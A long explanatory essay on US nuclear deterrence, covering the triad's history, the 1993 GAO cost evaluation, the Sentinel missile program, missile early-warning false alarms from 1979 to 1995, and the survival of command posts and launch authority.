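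The Air Force changed its doctrine too. Leaders of the Strategic Air Command, which ran its bombers, had opposed limited nuclear attacks until 1960. When Polaris threatened their mission, they began to favor strikes on Soviet military targets that spared cities. The early submarine missiles seemed too inaccurate for such strikes. The leaders had also refused to put their bombers in hardened shelters, partly because they planned to strike first, which suggests that surviving a first strike was not their main concern. The word "triad" came into use only in the early 1970s, when Air Force leaders were trying to explain why the country still needed bombers.

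Dodge accepts that the services fought over nuclear weapons but thinks it is a serious mistake to explain the triad by their rivalry alone. She has a point about the separate legs, since the danger to bombers parked in the open was one reason for developing land-based missiles in the 1950s, and Wohlstetter's comparison appeared before the first Polaris submarine went to sea. A 1963 Pentagon budget memo allowed each leg enough megatonnage to carry out assured destruction by itself. Friedman and colleagues observe that this makes sense only if two of the three legs might be lost. But the total also fit the forces McNamara already planned to buy.

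So the reasons for having forces that could survive a first strike were there from the start, but the claim that the country needs exactly these three forces came later. The triad may still be a good idea, but its existence is weak evidence that planners compared it with other ways to spend the money and found it best.

### The 1993 evaluation

In April 1990 the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked Congress's auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), for such a comparison. The GAO searched for earlier studies and found that the Defense Department had not examined its strategic forces so comprehensively in at least three decades. *The U.S. Nuclear Triad* (Chelimsky, 1993) summarized the GAO's eight classified reports for a Senate committee.

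Her staff compared existing weapons and proposed upgrades in all three legs, under conditions ranging from total surprise to ample warning. Their seven measures, including survival, communications, range, accuracy and reliability, overlapped considerably with Wohlstetter's obstacles. They also counted each system's cost over 30 years, including operations and support, which the Pentagon typically left out.

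The GAO found that officials had overstated the Soviet threat to every leg:

| Common belief | GAO's finding |
|---|---|
| Soviet missiles could destroy American silos in a surprise attack | The claim relied on the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy, yield and reliability, and ignored both early warning and retaliation by submarines and bombers |
| Soviet air defenses had grown dramatically, and the B-52 was too old to face them | The growth did not occur, and B-52 airframes had used only about half their expected life |
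| A breakthrough in detection might expose submarines | No current or foreseeable technology could reliably locate even one submerged American missile submarine |
| Orders reach submarines much more slowly and less reliably than silos | Communications with submarines were about as prompt and reliable |

The Navy's Trident D-5 also roughly matched the accuracy and reliability that the Air Force claimed for its best land-based missile, the Peacekeeper. Those claimed figures were doubtful, because they came from fewer than 25 test launches and the Defense Department refused to release key data on the Peacekeeper's warhead.

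The GAO divided the lifetime cost of each system by the number of warheads that would arrive. This measure suits a chain of steps, because a cheap missile destroyed in its silo delivers no warheads. The new B-2 bomber cost 2.5 to 5 times as much per arriving warhead as the Trident submarine force. Upgraded Minuteman missiles cost almost the same as Trident, but the Air Force then admitted that its Minuteman estimate was nearly 40 percent too low.

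Chelimsky concluded that submarines were the strongest and most cost-effective leg of the nuclear triad. She also valued bombers because a president can recall them and they are too slow for a surprise attack. The GAO questioned an expensive upgrade of the Minuteman missiles but did not propose scrapping the missiles themselves.

The Defense Department disagreed with several findings and objected that any review of old intelligence projections will find errors. Chelimsky answered that honest errors should go in both directions, while the department's projections were "rarely if ever understated". Some overstatement might be defensible as caution, since underestimating a nuclear threat could be disastrous. But the Pentagon did not apply the same caution to its own weapons, often inflating the performance of new systems and playing down that of old ones. Officials had also used the supposed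 danger to submarines to justify costly programs in the other two legs. Hedging is reasonable, but it can justify almost any program if nobody has to estimate how likely the danger is.

### Should the United States keep land-based missiles?

The strongest case for dropping land-based missiles starts from the GAO's findings that submarine missiles now match them in accuracy and communications, the two clear advantages land-based missiles once had. An attacker also knows where every silo is, so in a crisis a president might feel pressure to fire the missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them. Submarines don't create that pressure because they are hidden.

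Some critics would give up the bombers too. Friedman and colleagues estimated in 2013 that a smaller arsenal carried entirely on submarines would save about $20 billion a year. They also argued that no adversary could destroy all the submarines, and that the country would have time to adjust if this changed. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, had suggested a similar force in the Clinton administration's first nuclear review. It would have had as few as 10 submarines, each with 24 missiles carrying six warheads apiece. The total of 1,440 warheads is slightly more than all three legs carried in 2022 by treaty count. The services and their supporters in Congress opposed the idea, and the administration dropped it.

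Suppose, for illustration, that the submarine leg has a 95 percent chance of surviving and working, that each of the other two legs has an 80 percent chance, and that all three depend on a command system that works 80 percent of the time. The country could give up the other two legs and spend the savings on making the command system 90 percent reliable.

| Force | Chance of retaliating | Chance if an enemy can find all the submarines |
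|---|---|---|
| Submarines only | 76% | 0% |
| All three legs | 80% | 77% |
| Submarines only, with better command | 86% | 0% |

In normal conditions the extra legs add only four percentage points, while better command adds ten. But after a breakthrough in submarine detection, the extra legs are all the country has. With these numbers, they are the better purchase if the chance of a breakthrough is above about 7 percent. The example favors the extra legs because it ignores their greater need for early warning. People who agree about how well submarines perform can still disagree about the triad, because they also have to judge how likely a breakthrough is and how much notice it would give. The GAO's finding is more than 30 years old, and some researchers now ask whether AI could help to track submarines.

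Dodge adds that an opponent can influence that probability. If the United States gave up its land-based missiles, Russia and China could spend more on hunting U.S. submarines, and each success would be worth more to them.

She also argues that without the silos, an attacker would need to hit only "a handful" of sites, instead of hundreds, to destroy the nuclear forces and related bases on American soil. The Navy keeps its missile submarines at two bases and the Air Force keeps its nuclear bombers at three. This count leaves out the submarines at sea, which would retaliate, so the smaller number does not mean that an attacker could disarm the country. The argument is more persuasive about small attacks. Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers with conventional weapons in 2025, and an enemy might hope to destroy American bombers or a submarine the same way without starting a nuclear war, but nobody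 could attack 400 hardened silos like that.

A related claim is that silos would draw warheads away from the rest of the country. Dodge cites calculations in which a nuclear war with Russia causes 75 million casualties if the United States has land-based missiles and 125 million if it does not. These figures depend on the attacker aiming at the silos and having fewer warheads left for other targets. They are hard to reconcile with the view that the silos prevent an attack because destroying them would take too many warheads.

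Promptness is a weaker argument for land-based missiles. They are always on alert and can reach any target in under 30 minutes, but Chelimsky reported no practical difference in how long submarine missiles would take to arrive. Dodge makes the narrower point that a submarine may not always be ready to fire when a president wants it to. Even so, a country that only needs to retaliate can usually wait. Speed matters most for damage limitation, in which a country tries to destroy enemy missiles before they are fired.

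### Sentinel

The cost of keeping land-based missiles has risen sharply since these arguments were first made. The Air Force plans to replace Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, with a new missile called Sentinel. According to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026), the original estimate for the program was $77.7 billion. By January 2024, its projected cost had reached about $160 billion, which triggered a legally required review. That July, the Pentagon decided to continue with a restructured program, estimated at $140.9 billion, but withdrew its approval for full development until the restructuring was finished.

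Most of the increase came from construction. The Air Force had expected to reuse the Minuteman silos and much of their supporting equipment, but found that many were too old or too expensive to upgrade. In 2025 it decided to dig 450 new silos. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that as many as 120 of them could be on land the Air Force would have to acquire. The $141 billion program comes to over $310 million per silo, including the missiles, launch centers and development. The $141 billion estimate may still be too low. General Dale White, who oversees the program, told senators that a new estimate would be ready in the summer of 2026, but in September Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that it was not ready.

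Without a reliable price, nobody can say what more spending on this leg would achieve. Keeping the old missiles is no longer an easy alternative either. The Government Accountability Office has warned that Minuteman III may have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned (Military Times, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*, 2026). Admiral Richard has said that the drawings for some parts no longer exist.

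The overrun strengthens critics' argument about cost but weakens their argument that a submarine-only force would be safe, which depends on the country having time to adjust to a new threat. In the 1950s, the Air Force launched its first intercontinental missile about four years after setting up a missile office. Sentinel entered full development in 2020, and the Air Force now expects the first missiles to be ready in the early 2030s. A country that scrapped its silos and then discovered that its submarines were exposed might wait a decade or more for a replacement.

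### After New START

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. To stay within its limits, the United States had kept 50 of its 450 silos empty, put a single warhead on each land-based missile and closed four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine. It can now reverse all three measures. Each Minuteman missile can carry up to three warheads, so the 400 in silos could carry 1,200 without the Air Force waiting for Sentinel, their planned replacement.

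Adding warheads would make the silos more attractive targets, though. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each silo to be confident of destroying it. Those two warheads would eliminate only one if the missile inside carries a single warhead, but three if it carries three. The 2010 nuclear review had described single-warhead missiles as stabilizing for this kind of reason. Extra warheads on submarines at sea carry less of this risk because the attacker does not know where to aim.

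The main argument for a larger force is that the United States now has to deter Russia and China together. During the Cold War, American planners assumed that whatever deterred Moscow would also deter Beijing, which had far fewer weapons. In 2023 a congressional commission called the existing modernization plan "necessary, but not sufficient" for a world with two nuclear rivals of comparable strength. In his 2024 guidance, President Biden told planners to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time, according to the Congressional Research Service.

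How many more weapons this requires depends on what the weapons are for. If the aim is to threaten each country with unacceptable damage, the United States needs enough surviving warheads to retaliate against one rival and still hold back a reserve for the other. The 1960s estimates showed diminishing returns, so the addition would probably be limited. If the aim is to destroy the rivals' own nuclear forces, every new Chinese silo adds a target, and the requirement grows as long as China keeps building. American war plans have long aimed most weapons at military targets, a choice Dodge defends on moral and strategic grounds. Much of the pressure for a bigger arsenal therefore comes from the targets planners choose, and a larger force built to destroy the rivals' nuclear forces would face the same cost-exchange problem that damage limitation faced in 1964.

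## Intelligence and early warning

Bombers and land-based missiles depend on warning more than submarines do, and that warning comes in two kinds. Strategic warning is evidence that an opponent is preparing an attack. It comes from intercepted messages, photographs, agents and troop movements, and it may arrive days or months ahead. Tactical warning is evidence that the attack is under way, which in a nuclear war means that sensors have detected missiles in flight. (Not everyone draws the line there. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count the detection of launches as strategic warning too.)

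Strategic warning matters more to American bombers than it did in the Cold War, because they are no longer kept armed from day to day. With a few days' notice, the Air Force could arm them and spread them over more airfields, and the Navy could send more submarines to sea. But an opponent might mistake these precautions for preparations to attack. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program created in 1979 to estimate the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. Armed bombers leaving their bases would presumably have raised its estimate.

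### From launch to decision

The United States looks for missiles with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars, which then track the missile itself. US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alarms of 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), calls this pairing a fundamental feature of the design because officers can check an ambiguous signal from one type of sensor against the other.

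At that time four command posts judged the data together: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska; the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's alternate post in Maryland. They conferred at three levels. At the first, duty officers compared what they saw. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined a second conference, and steps to protect the forces began. The third would bring in the president.

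Between January 1979 and June 1980, the duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and 147 more about detections that might threaten North America. Four alarms reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) estimate that a land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched missile about 15, and that the president would have at most six minutes to decide. The table shows how the 30 minutes might pass in a land-based attack. Its figures are illustrative, except for the flight time and the six minutes.

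| Stage | Minutes after launch |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the burning motors | 1 |
| Duty officers compare data in a first conference | 1–5 |
| Senior officers join, and bomber crews start their engines | 5–10 |
| Northern radars track the missiles, and officers brief the president | 10–15 |
| The president decides | 15–21 |
| Crews receive, check and carry out the order | 21–26 |
| Warheads land | 30 |

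A submarine attack doesn't leave enough time for all these stages. Coastal radars detect a submarine missile sooner, so the president might start deciding at minute five. Six minutes to decide and five to carry out the order would then last until minute 16, a minute after the first warheads land. Officials would have to shorten or skip a stage. Hart and Goldwater also warned that submarine missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning and command network early in an attack, so the people who receive the warning may not survive long enough to use it.

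### What the minutes buy

With a few minutes' warning, bombers on alert can take off and leaders can leave their offices. Both steps are easy to reverse. In June 1980 the Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines on a false alarm and then shut them down, and Hart and Goldwater thought the command was right to act so early. Leaders can also use the time to launch under attack, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so this decision needs much better evidence than the other two.

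Launch under attack helps deter a first strike because an attacker wastes any warhead that lands on an empty silo, and cannot be sure in advance that the silos will be full. Firing early also uses the command network while it is intact. Lowther and McGiffin think the alternative, absorbing the strike and then responding, would mean accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the country's leaders, and damage to the arsenal and its communications. It might also require new missiles that move by road and rail.

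Launch under attack would not save the people whom incoming warheads are about to kill, because firing American missiles does not stop warheads already in flight. Its military benefit is also limited, because land-based missiles carried only 28 percent of the warheads in the 2022 treaty count, and submarines at sea can fire later. That benefit must be weighed against the risk that a president acting on a false alarm would start the war the missiles are meant to prevent.

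The government has kept the ability to launch under attack as a deterrent while trying to depend on it less. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the option's role in war plans. This is a sensible compromise, since an attacker has to worry about the option even if a president would probably not use it. The threat may become less convincing over time if nobody intends to carry it out, but the submarines' deterrent effect does not depend on it.

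### How much to trust an alarm

Whether a president should believe an alarm depends partly on how often real attacks happen. Suppose that the system gives one false alarm a year, that the chance of an attack in any year is 0.1 percent, and that the system never misses a real attack. All these inputs are illustrative. In a thousand years there would be about a thousand false alarms and one real one:

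chance that an alarm is real = 0.001 / (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

An alarm would mean an attack about once in a thousand times, even though the system catches every attack. Now suppose officers wait for a second, independent type of sensor to agree, and that this cuts false alarms to one in a thousand years:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.001) = 50%

Adding a second sensor makes an alarm about 500 times as believable. But a president who always fired when both sensors agreed would still start a war by mistake as often as he answered a real attack.

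Strategic warning changes the other input, the estimated risk of attack. The last column below assumes a severe crisis in which intelligence analysts estimate that risk at a rate of 10 percent a year.

| False alarms | Chance an alarm is real, normal times | Chance an alarm is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.1% | 9% |
| One in 100 years | 9% | 91% |
| One in 1,000 years | 50% | 99% |

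The two kinds of warning therefore make each other more useful, provided the strategic warning is right. If a government wrongly believes that its opponent is about to strike, it will find a false alarm far more convincing than it should. A crisis may also bring more false alarms, because both sides move forces and hold exercises.

The middle row shows the case where the second sensor is less independent than it looks. Two systems that each give one ten-minute false alarm a year would overlap by chance about once in 26,000 years. Nearly all false alarms that appear on both would therefore have a shared cause, such as a flaw in the computer that processes data from both.

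Waiting for two sensors to agree also makes officers miss more attacks. If each sensor independently detects 90 percent of attacks and officers require both, they will recognize only 81 percent. An attacker could then delay the response by blinding one sensor.

### The false alarms of 1979 to 1995

The best-known false alarms had quite different causes:

| Date | Cause | Length | What stopped it |
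|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data in NORAD's live computer | At least six minutes; accounts differ | Sensors showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment | About 30 minutes | Sensors showed no missiles, and the numbers made no sense |
| 6 June 1980 | The same chip | Minutes, with further false signals afterwards | The same checks |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight on high clouds, seen by a Soviet satellite | About 23 minutes | A duty officer's judgment, then silence from the radars |
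| 25 January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | Less than the rocket's 24-minute flight | Russian radar showed it moving away |

The 1979 alarm was the most convincing, because the test data described the kind of attack that officers expected. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that displays in several places at once showed an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and silos. Agreement between the screens did not confirm an attack, because NORAD's computer automatically sent its warnings to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to *False Alarm*, a memorandum written for President Carter.

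Kimball (2019) recounts in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command plane took off. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone him when word came that the attack was not real. Press reports at the time said the alarm lasted six minutes. But according to documents published by the National Security Archive, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway".

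The alarms of 1980 were easier to dismiss. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in which zeros stood for the number of attacking missiles, and a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. Displays at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more, then none, then land-based missiles, while those at the Pentagon showed something else. NORAD saw nothing unusual because it had no display of what it was sending out. Officers at all the posts could check data directly from some of the sensors, which showed no missiles.

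The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that an alarm on 28 May had come from the same equipment but lasted only six seconds. After the 3 June alarm, engineers installed software to recognize a repeat, but it did not immediately identify the error on 6 June.

Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, since people had correctly judged the false data at every step. Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". The senators worried instead that the confusion might have stopped the same officers from recognizing a real attack if one had followed. An enemy who could insert false data might want to make the next warning look like another computer fault, rather than to cause a launch.

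In the Soviet case, the satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and did not trust the new system. He told the BBC in 2013 that 23 minutes passed before he was sure. His reasoning was good, but it would have led him to dismiss a small, real strike aimed at Soviet leaders, and it would not have identified the 1979 test data as a false alarm.

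A second type of sensor might not have helped in 1995, because the Norwegian rocket was real. Russian radar crews thought its path resembled that of a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was in use before the crews established that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts still dispute how dangerous the incident was. A more reliable way to pass on launch notices would have been an inexpensive remedy.

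### Would more sensors help?

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, gave the classic argument that collecting more information may not prevent a surprise. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she called the evidence that pointed to the Japanese attack of 1941 "signals" and the irrelevant or contradictory information around it "noise". American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, one of which asked for details of where ships were moored in Pearl Harbor. But Tokyo also asked about other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia. The important signals became obvious only after Pearl Harbor was attacked.

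Even the tactical warning failed. On the morning of the attack, an Army radar in Hawaii detected the approaching aircraft almost an hour before the first bombs fell. The officer who took the report assumed they were American bombers due from California. The radar had worked well, but nobody had arranged a second source he could use to identify the planes.

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disagreed with Wohlstetter's diagnosis. In *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991), he argued that no intercepted message mentioned an attack there, so analysts had too little information rather than too much. If he is right, better collection could have helped, especially against the Japanese naval codes that the Americans could not yet read. The two views justify different budgets, but they could both be partly right, because more intercepts help if they contain information about the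 target, and many do not.

The political scientist Richard Betts doubted that any reform could prevent intelligence failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), he argued that the worst mistakes seldom come from the people who collect information and more often come from the leaders who use it. These leaders must act on ambiguous evidence, and they tend to fit it to what they already believe. Each remedy brings a new problem. If analysts always warn of the worst case, leaders order needless alerts and stop listening. For example, Israel mobilized in the spring of 1973 against an attack that did not come, and it was slow to mobilize that October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the accepted view, colleagues may come to treat the objections as a ritual.

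His argument applies less to missile warning than to strategic warning, because a sensor can detect a missile flying toward the United States but not what a foreign leader intends to do next month. So there is a good case for buying two types of missile sensor, and enough of each that some would survive an attack. Further sensors connected to the same computer may add very little.

The record of 1979 and 1980 supports this view, since the computers failed while the sensors were working. The GAO found that the Air Force had accepted NORAD's new computer system in September 1979 despite warnings about serious problems. Officials had conceived the system in 1968, and according to Hart and Goldwater they had to buy such computers under the same rules as payroll computers. NORAD responded to the false alarms by adding error checks, changing the test message's format and building a separate test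 facility. In 1981 the GAO thought these changes should prevent the same errors. But GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony to Congress a few years later, reported that false events had not stopped.

Betts's argument also suggests spending some of the money on forces that can survive an attack without launching early, such as submarines. Leaders make worse judgments when they have only minutes to decide, and more sensors can't give them much more time because a missile's flight is short. Survivable forces let leaders wait for better evidence, so they can partly substitute for warning satellites.

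### American warning satellites in 2026

The United States is behind schedule in replacing its missile warning satellites. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, a type first launched in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The newer Space-Based Infrared System now provides most of the warning. According to MeriTalk, it has six dedicated satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, and two sensors on classified satellites in polar orbits.

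The next generation was due to start replacing these in late 2025. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) attributes the first delay to development problems and a shortage of launch slots. Raytheon's parent company, RTX (2026), announced in April that the first satellite was complete, but by then the Space Force had stopped using the Vulcan rocket for military missions because of a booster failure in February. In October the service moved six launches from Vulcan to SpaceX, including a next-generation warning satellite now assigned to Falcon Heavy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX*. Vulcan's return to flight in November, on a commercial mission, also went wrong, according to Jewett's *ULA Vulcan Rocket Suffers Anomaly During First Amazon Leo Launch* (2026).

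Coverage of the Arctic, which Russian missiles would cross, is in dispute. The Space Force asked for $1.5 billion for the next-generation program in fiscal 2027 but nothing for its polar satellites, because it expects new satellites in lower orbits to cover the region instead. ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities* reports that a House committee voted to authorize $415 million for the polar satellites anyway.

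The first large group in low orbit will have 154 operational satellites, according to *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites* (Smith, 2026). Only 28 of them will track missiles, and the other 126 will relay data. The group had 63 satellites in orbit by July and should begin service in 2027. SpaceX launched another 21 relay satellites on 10 October, according to *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military* (Wall, 2026).

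An attacker would find dozens of small satellites harder to destroy than six large ones. The small satellites will also view each launch from several angles, which should help rule out errors like the one caused by reflected sunlight in 1983. But they too detect infrared light, so the ground radars still have to supply the second type of evidence. The Space Force could move its satellite off Vulcan because another company could launch it. With Vulcan out of service, the Space Force relies on SpaceX's Falcon rockets for both the high-orbit and low-orbit replacements, and a fault that grounded the Falcons would delay both.

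## Command posts, bunkers and the chain of authority

Warning helps only if the people who receive it live long enough to use it and can still send orders to the forces. An attack meant to kill those people or cut off their communications is called a decapitation strike. It tempts an attacker because a country has far fewer command posts than missiles. Suppose the United States ran its nuclear forces from 30 fixed sites and an attacker aimed two warheads at each target. Destroying the command posts would take 60 warheads, while destroying 400 missile silos would take 800 and still leave the submarines at sea.

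But the submarines need an order, so an intact arsenal may not deter an opponent who expects that nobody will be left to use it. Edelman (2026), a former undersecretary of defense, calls decapitation probably the only imaginable route to decisive victory in a nuclear war in *The Three-Body Problem*. He thinks such an attack is unlikely but worth heavy spending to prevent. He notes that the scholar James Acton considers the danger to American command systems manageable.

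Command was one of Wohlstetter's six obstacles, but it is itself a chain. Ashton Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, imagined a limited Soviet attack and a limited American reply, after which Soviet leaders call off the war. Eight things have to go right. For example, American sensors must describe the attack correctly, the orders to retaliate must arrive, and Soviet leaders must understand what the reply means. Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, gave each step an arbitrary 10 percent chance of going wrong:

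0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The war ends as planned only 43 percent of the time. Simple retaliation requires fewer steps, but Carter thought even that would be hard to guarantee.

### Why bunkers became less safe

One way to protect commanders is to put them in underground bunkers. NORAD built a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The Pentagon has an alternate post at Raven Rock, near the Pennsylvania-Maryland border, and civilian leaders have a refuge at Mount Weather in Virginia. A bunker can hold a large staff for weeks, along with the displays, radios and codes that surviving leaders would need. But it can't move, and Edelman expects that an enemy attempting decapitation would destroy the fixed sites, whose locations are well known.

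Accurate missiles are especially dangerous to bunkers. Let *r* be the distance at which a warhead destroys a given bunker, and *m* the distance by which half the warheads miss. A standard approximation is:

chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*m*)²)

If a warhead's lethal radius, *r*, equals its median miss distance, it has a 50 percent chance of destroying the bunker. Halving the miss distance raises the chance to 94 percent. Achieving the same gain with a bigger warhead would take eight times the yield, because *r* grows with the cube root of yield. To bring the chance back to 50 percent, the defender would have to build a bunker that withstands roughly eight times the blast pressure, and the next improvement in accuracy would raise the chance again.

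Very large warheads threaten the deepest bunkers. According to Blair's *Mad Fiction* (2014), the main American weapon against them was the Titan II missile, which carried a nine-megaton warhead.

Planners in the early 1960s wanted some command posts to be heavily fortified and others to be mobile. Mobility became more urgent in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union had accurate missiles with several warheads each. Officials also feared that a submarine might fire a missile on a low, fast path that reached Washington with very little warning. Edelman writes that these dangers led to extensive work under Presidents Carter and Reagan on command systems and on continuity of government, meaning plans to keep a lawful government working after an attack.

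The Soviet Union continued to rely heavily on underground facilities. *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, a press report from 1980, counted 75 underground command posts inside Moscow's ring road and shelters for about 110,000 officials. It also described airborne posts, some always in flight. Countries with smaller arsenals have fewer alternatives. Saltini and colleagues report concerns that India and Pakistan could lose control through a single point of failure, because they keep their command hubs close to their political centers.

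### Command posts in the air

An attacker cannot easily aim a ballistic missile at an airplane that will be somewhere else when the warhead arrives. In 1985 the United States relied on three kinds of aircraft:

- The National Emergency Airborne Command Post was a modified Boeing 747 for the president and the secretary of defense.
- Looking Glass was the Strategic Air Command's own post. From 1961 until 1990, the command kept at least one in the air at all times with a general on board.
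- TACAMO, short for "take charge and move out", relayed orders to submarines.

Seawater blocks most radio waves, but very low frequencies penetrate a few meters, so a submarine can receive messages through an antenna trailed just below the surface. Large transmitters on land send these signals in peacetime. Because those transmitters would be easy to destroy, TACAMO aircraft can send the signals instead, using a trailing antenna several miles long.

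The president's plane was most vulnerable on the ground. A missile from a submarine near the coast could reach its airfield within 10 minutes, and the crew needed several of those minutes to board, start the engines and take off. Blair thinks the plane would probably have left without the president, who would have gone by helicopter to meet it somewhere else. Looking Glass avoided this problem by keeping a plane in the air at all times.

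An airborne command post still has to survive dust from nuclear explosions, which can damage its engines, and the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation that can damage electronics. Unless it can refuel, a president on board may have only hours to decide, whereas a bunker might last for weeks.

The Air Force is replacing the president's airborne command post with the E-4C Survivable Airborne Operations Center, which will cost $13 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*. General Stephen Davis told senators in April 2026 that a contractor in Ohio was converting four Boeing 747-8s, and that the first should reach its base in Omaha in the early 2030s. The program costs about 9 percent as much as the latest estimate for Sentinel, and could easily be the better purchase if command is the weakest part of the system. But the new planes will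 still have to take off in time. Omaha's distance from the sea gives the crews a few more minutes, although the base is also far from the president.

### Blair's study and the Reagan program

*Strategic Command and Control* (Blair, 1985) examined what the command system could still do after a first strike, whereas most analysts in the early 1980s judged deterrence by how many weapons would survive one. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, traced the system's development over three decades, including its backup channels, written procedures and survival tactics. He then compared these with the improved Soviet weapons and with the damage that large numbers of nuclear explosions would do to communications.

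Assuming a surprise attack, he found that the command system might be unable to reach either the people who make the decision or the units that carry it out. He concluded that this weakness ruled out effective retaliation and invited the Soviet Union to strike first.

In his 2014 essay, Blair wrote that all the official decapitation studies declassified by then had concluded that a "small number" of Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. This depends heavily on surprise, because after a week of crisis more command aircraft would probably be in the air and leaders might have left Washington.

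Blair also wrote a report on the subject for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Panic at the Pentagon* recounts that the Pentagon raised the report to the highest level of classification, so that Blair could no longer read his own work, and burned the copies it had collected. This shows that officials took the report seriously, but not that Blair was right, since a list of weak points would be worth hiding even if most were minor.

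The Reagan administration had made command a key part of its plan to modernize nuclear forces before Blair's book appeared, and the book analyzes its proposals. Even so, command systems received only about 10 percent of spending on strategic forces in 1985, according to Ashton Carter. The Congressional Budget Office's figures for 2025–2034 imply about 25 percent, although the two estimates may not count the same things.

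Edelman says spending was low partly because no part of the bureaucracy owned the command system. The Navy wanted submarines and the Air Force wanted bombers, but neither gained much from a radio link that served both. He found that the system got funding after presidents and other senior officials took part in exercises and saw the failures themselves.

### Successors and orders given in advance

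Bunkers and aircraft may fail to protect a leader, so a line of succession settles in advance who takes over. Only the U.S. president can order the use of the country's nuclear weapons. If the president dies, that power passes down a list of successors, so in theory someone is always in charge. But many of those successors work in Washington and could die together. Someone would also have to find the highest-ranking survivor, who would then have to prove to the forces that the order was genuine, and the procedures for doing this are secret.

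Another remedy is predelegation, which means delegating the authority before an attack. President Eisenhower began with air defense weapons in the mid-1950s, according to Burr (2001). In late 1959 he approved instructions that covered top commanders more generally, as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes.

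The conditions were fairly strict. The most likely case was a first strike on the United States after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and Defense Department officials, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required officers to confirm by an approved procedure that a nuclear attack had occurred. A draft from two years earlier, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), would have limited commanders to the number and size of weapons they needed against military targets.

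These conditions worked less well in practice. Radio contact between Washington and Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii regularly failed for part of the day, so nearly every day Admiral Harry Felt met one condition for using his authority. He passed similar authority down to commanders whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

President Kennedy's advisers thought the arrangement could lead to an unauthorized launch and urged him to end it. According to Blair, he neither signed new letters nor withdrew the old ones. General Thomas Power, who ran the Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that he could order an attack if the lines to Kennedy went dead.

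Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", and a copy stays in a safe on every missile submarine. The captain opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. In it, the prime minister may instruct the captain to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgment or place himself under an ally's command. An enemy who destroyed London could not be sure which instruction the letter contained. But the prime minister cannot foresee the circumstances of an attack, and the captain has to judge whether radio silence means that the government is gone.

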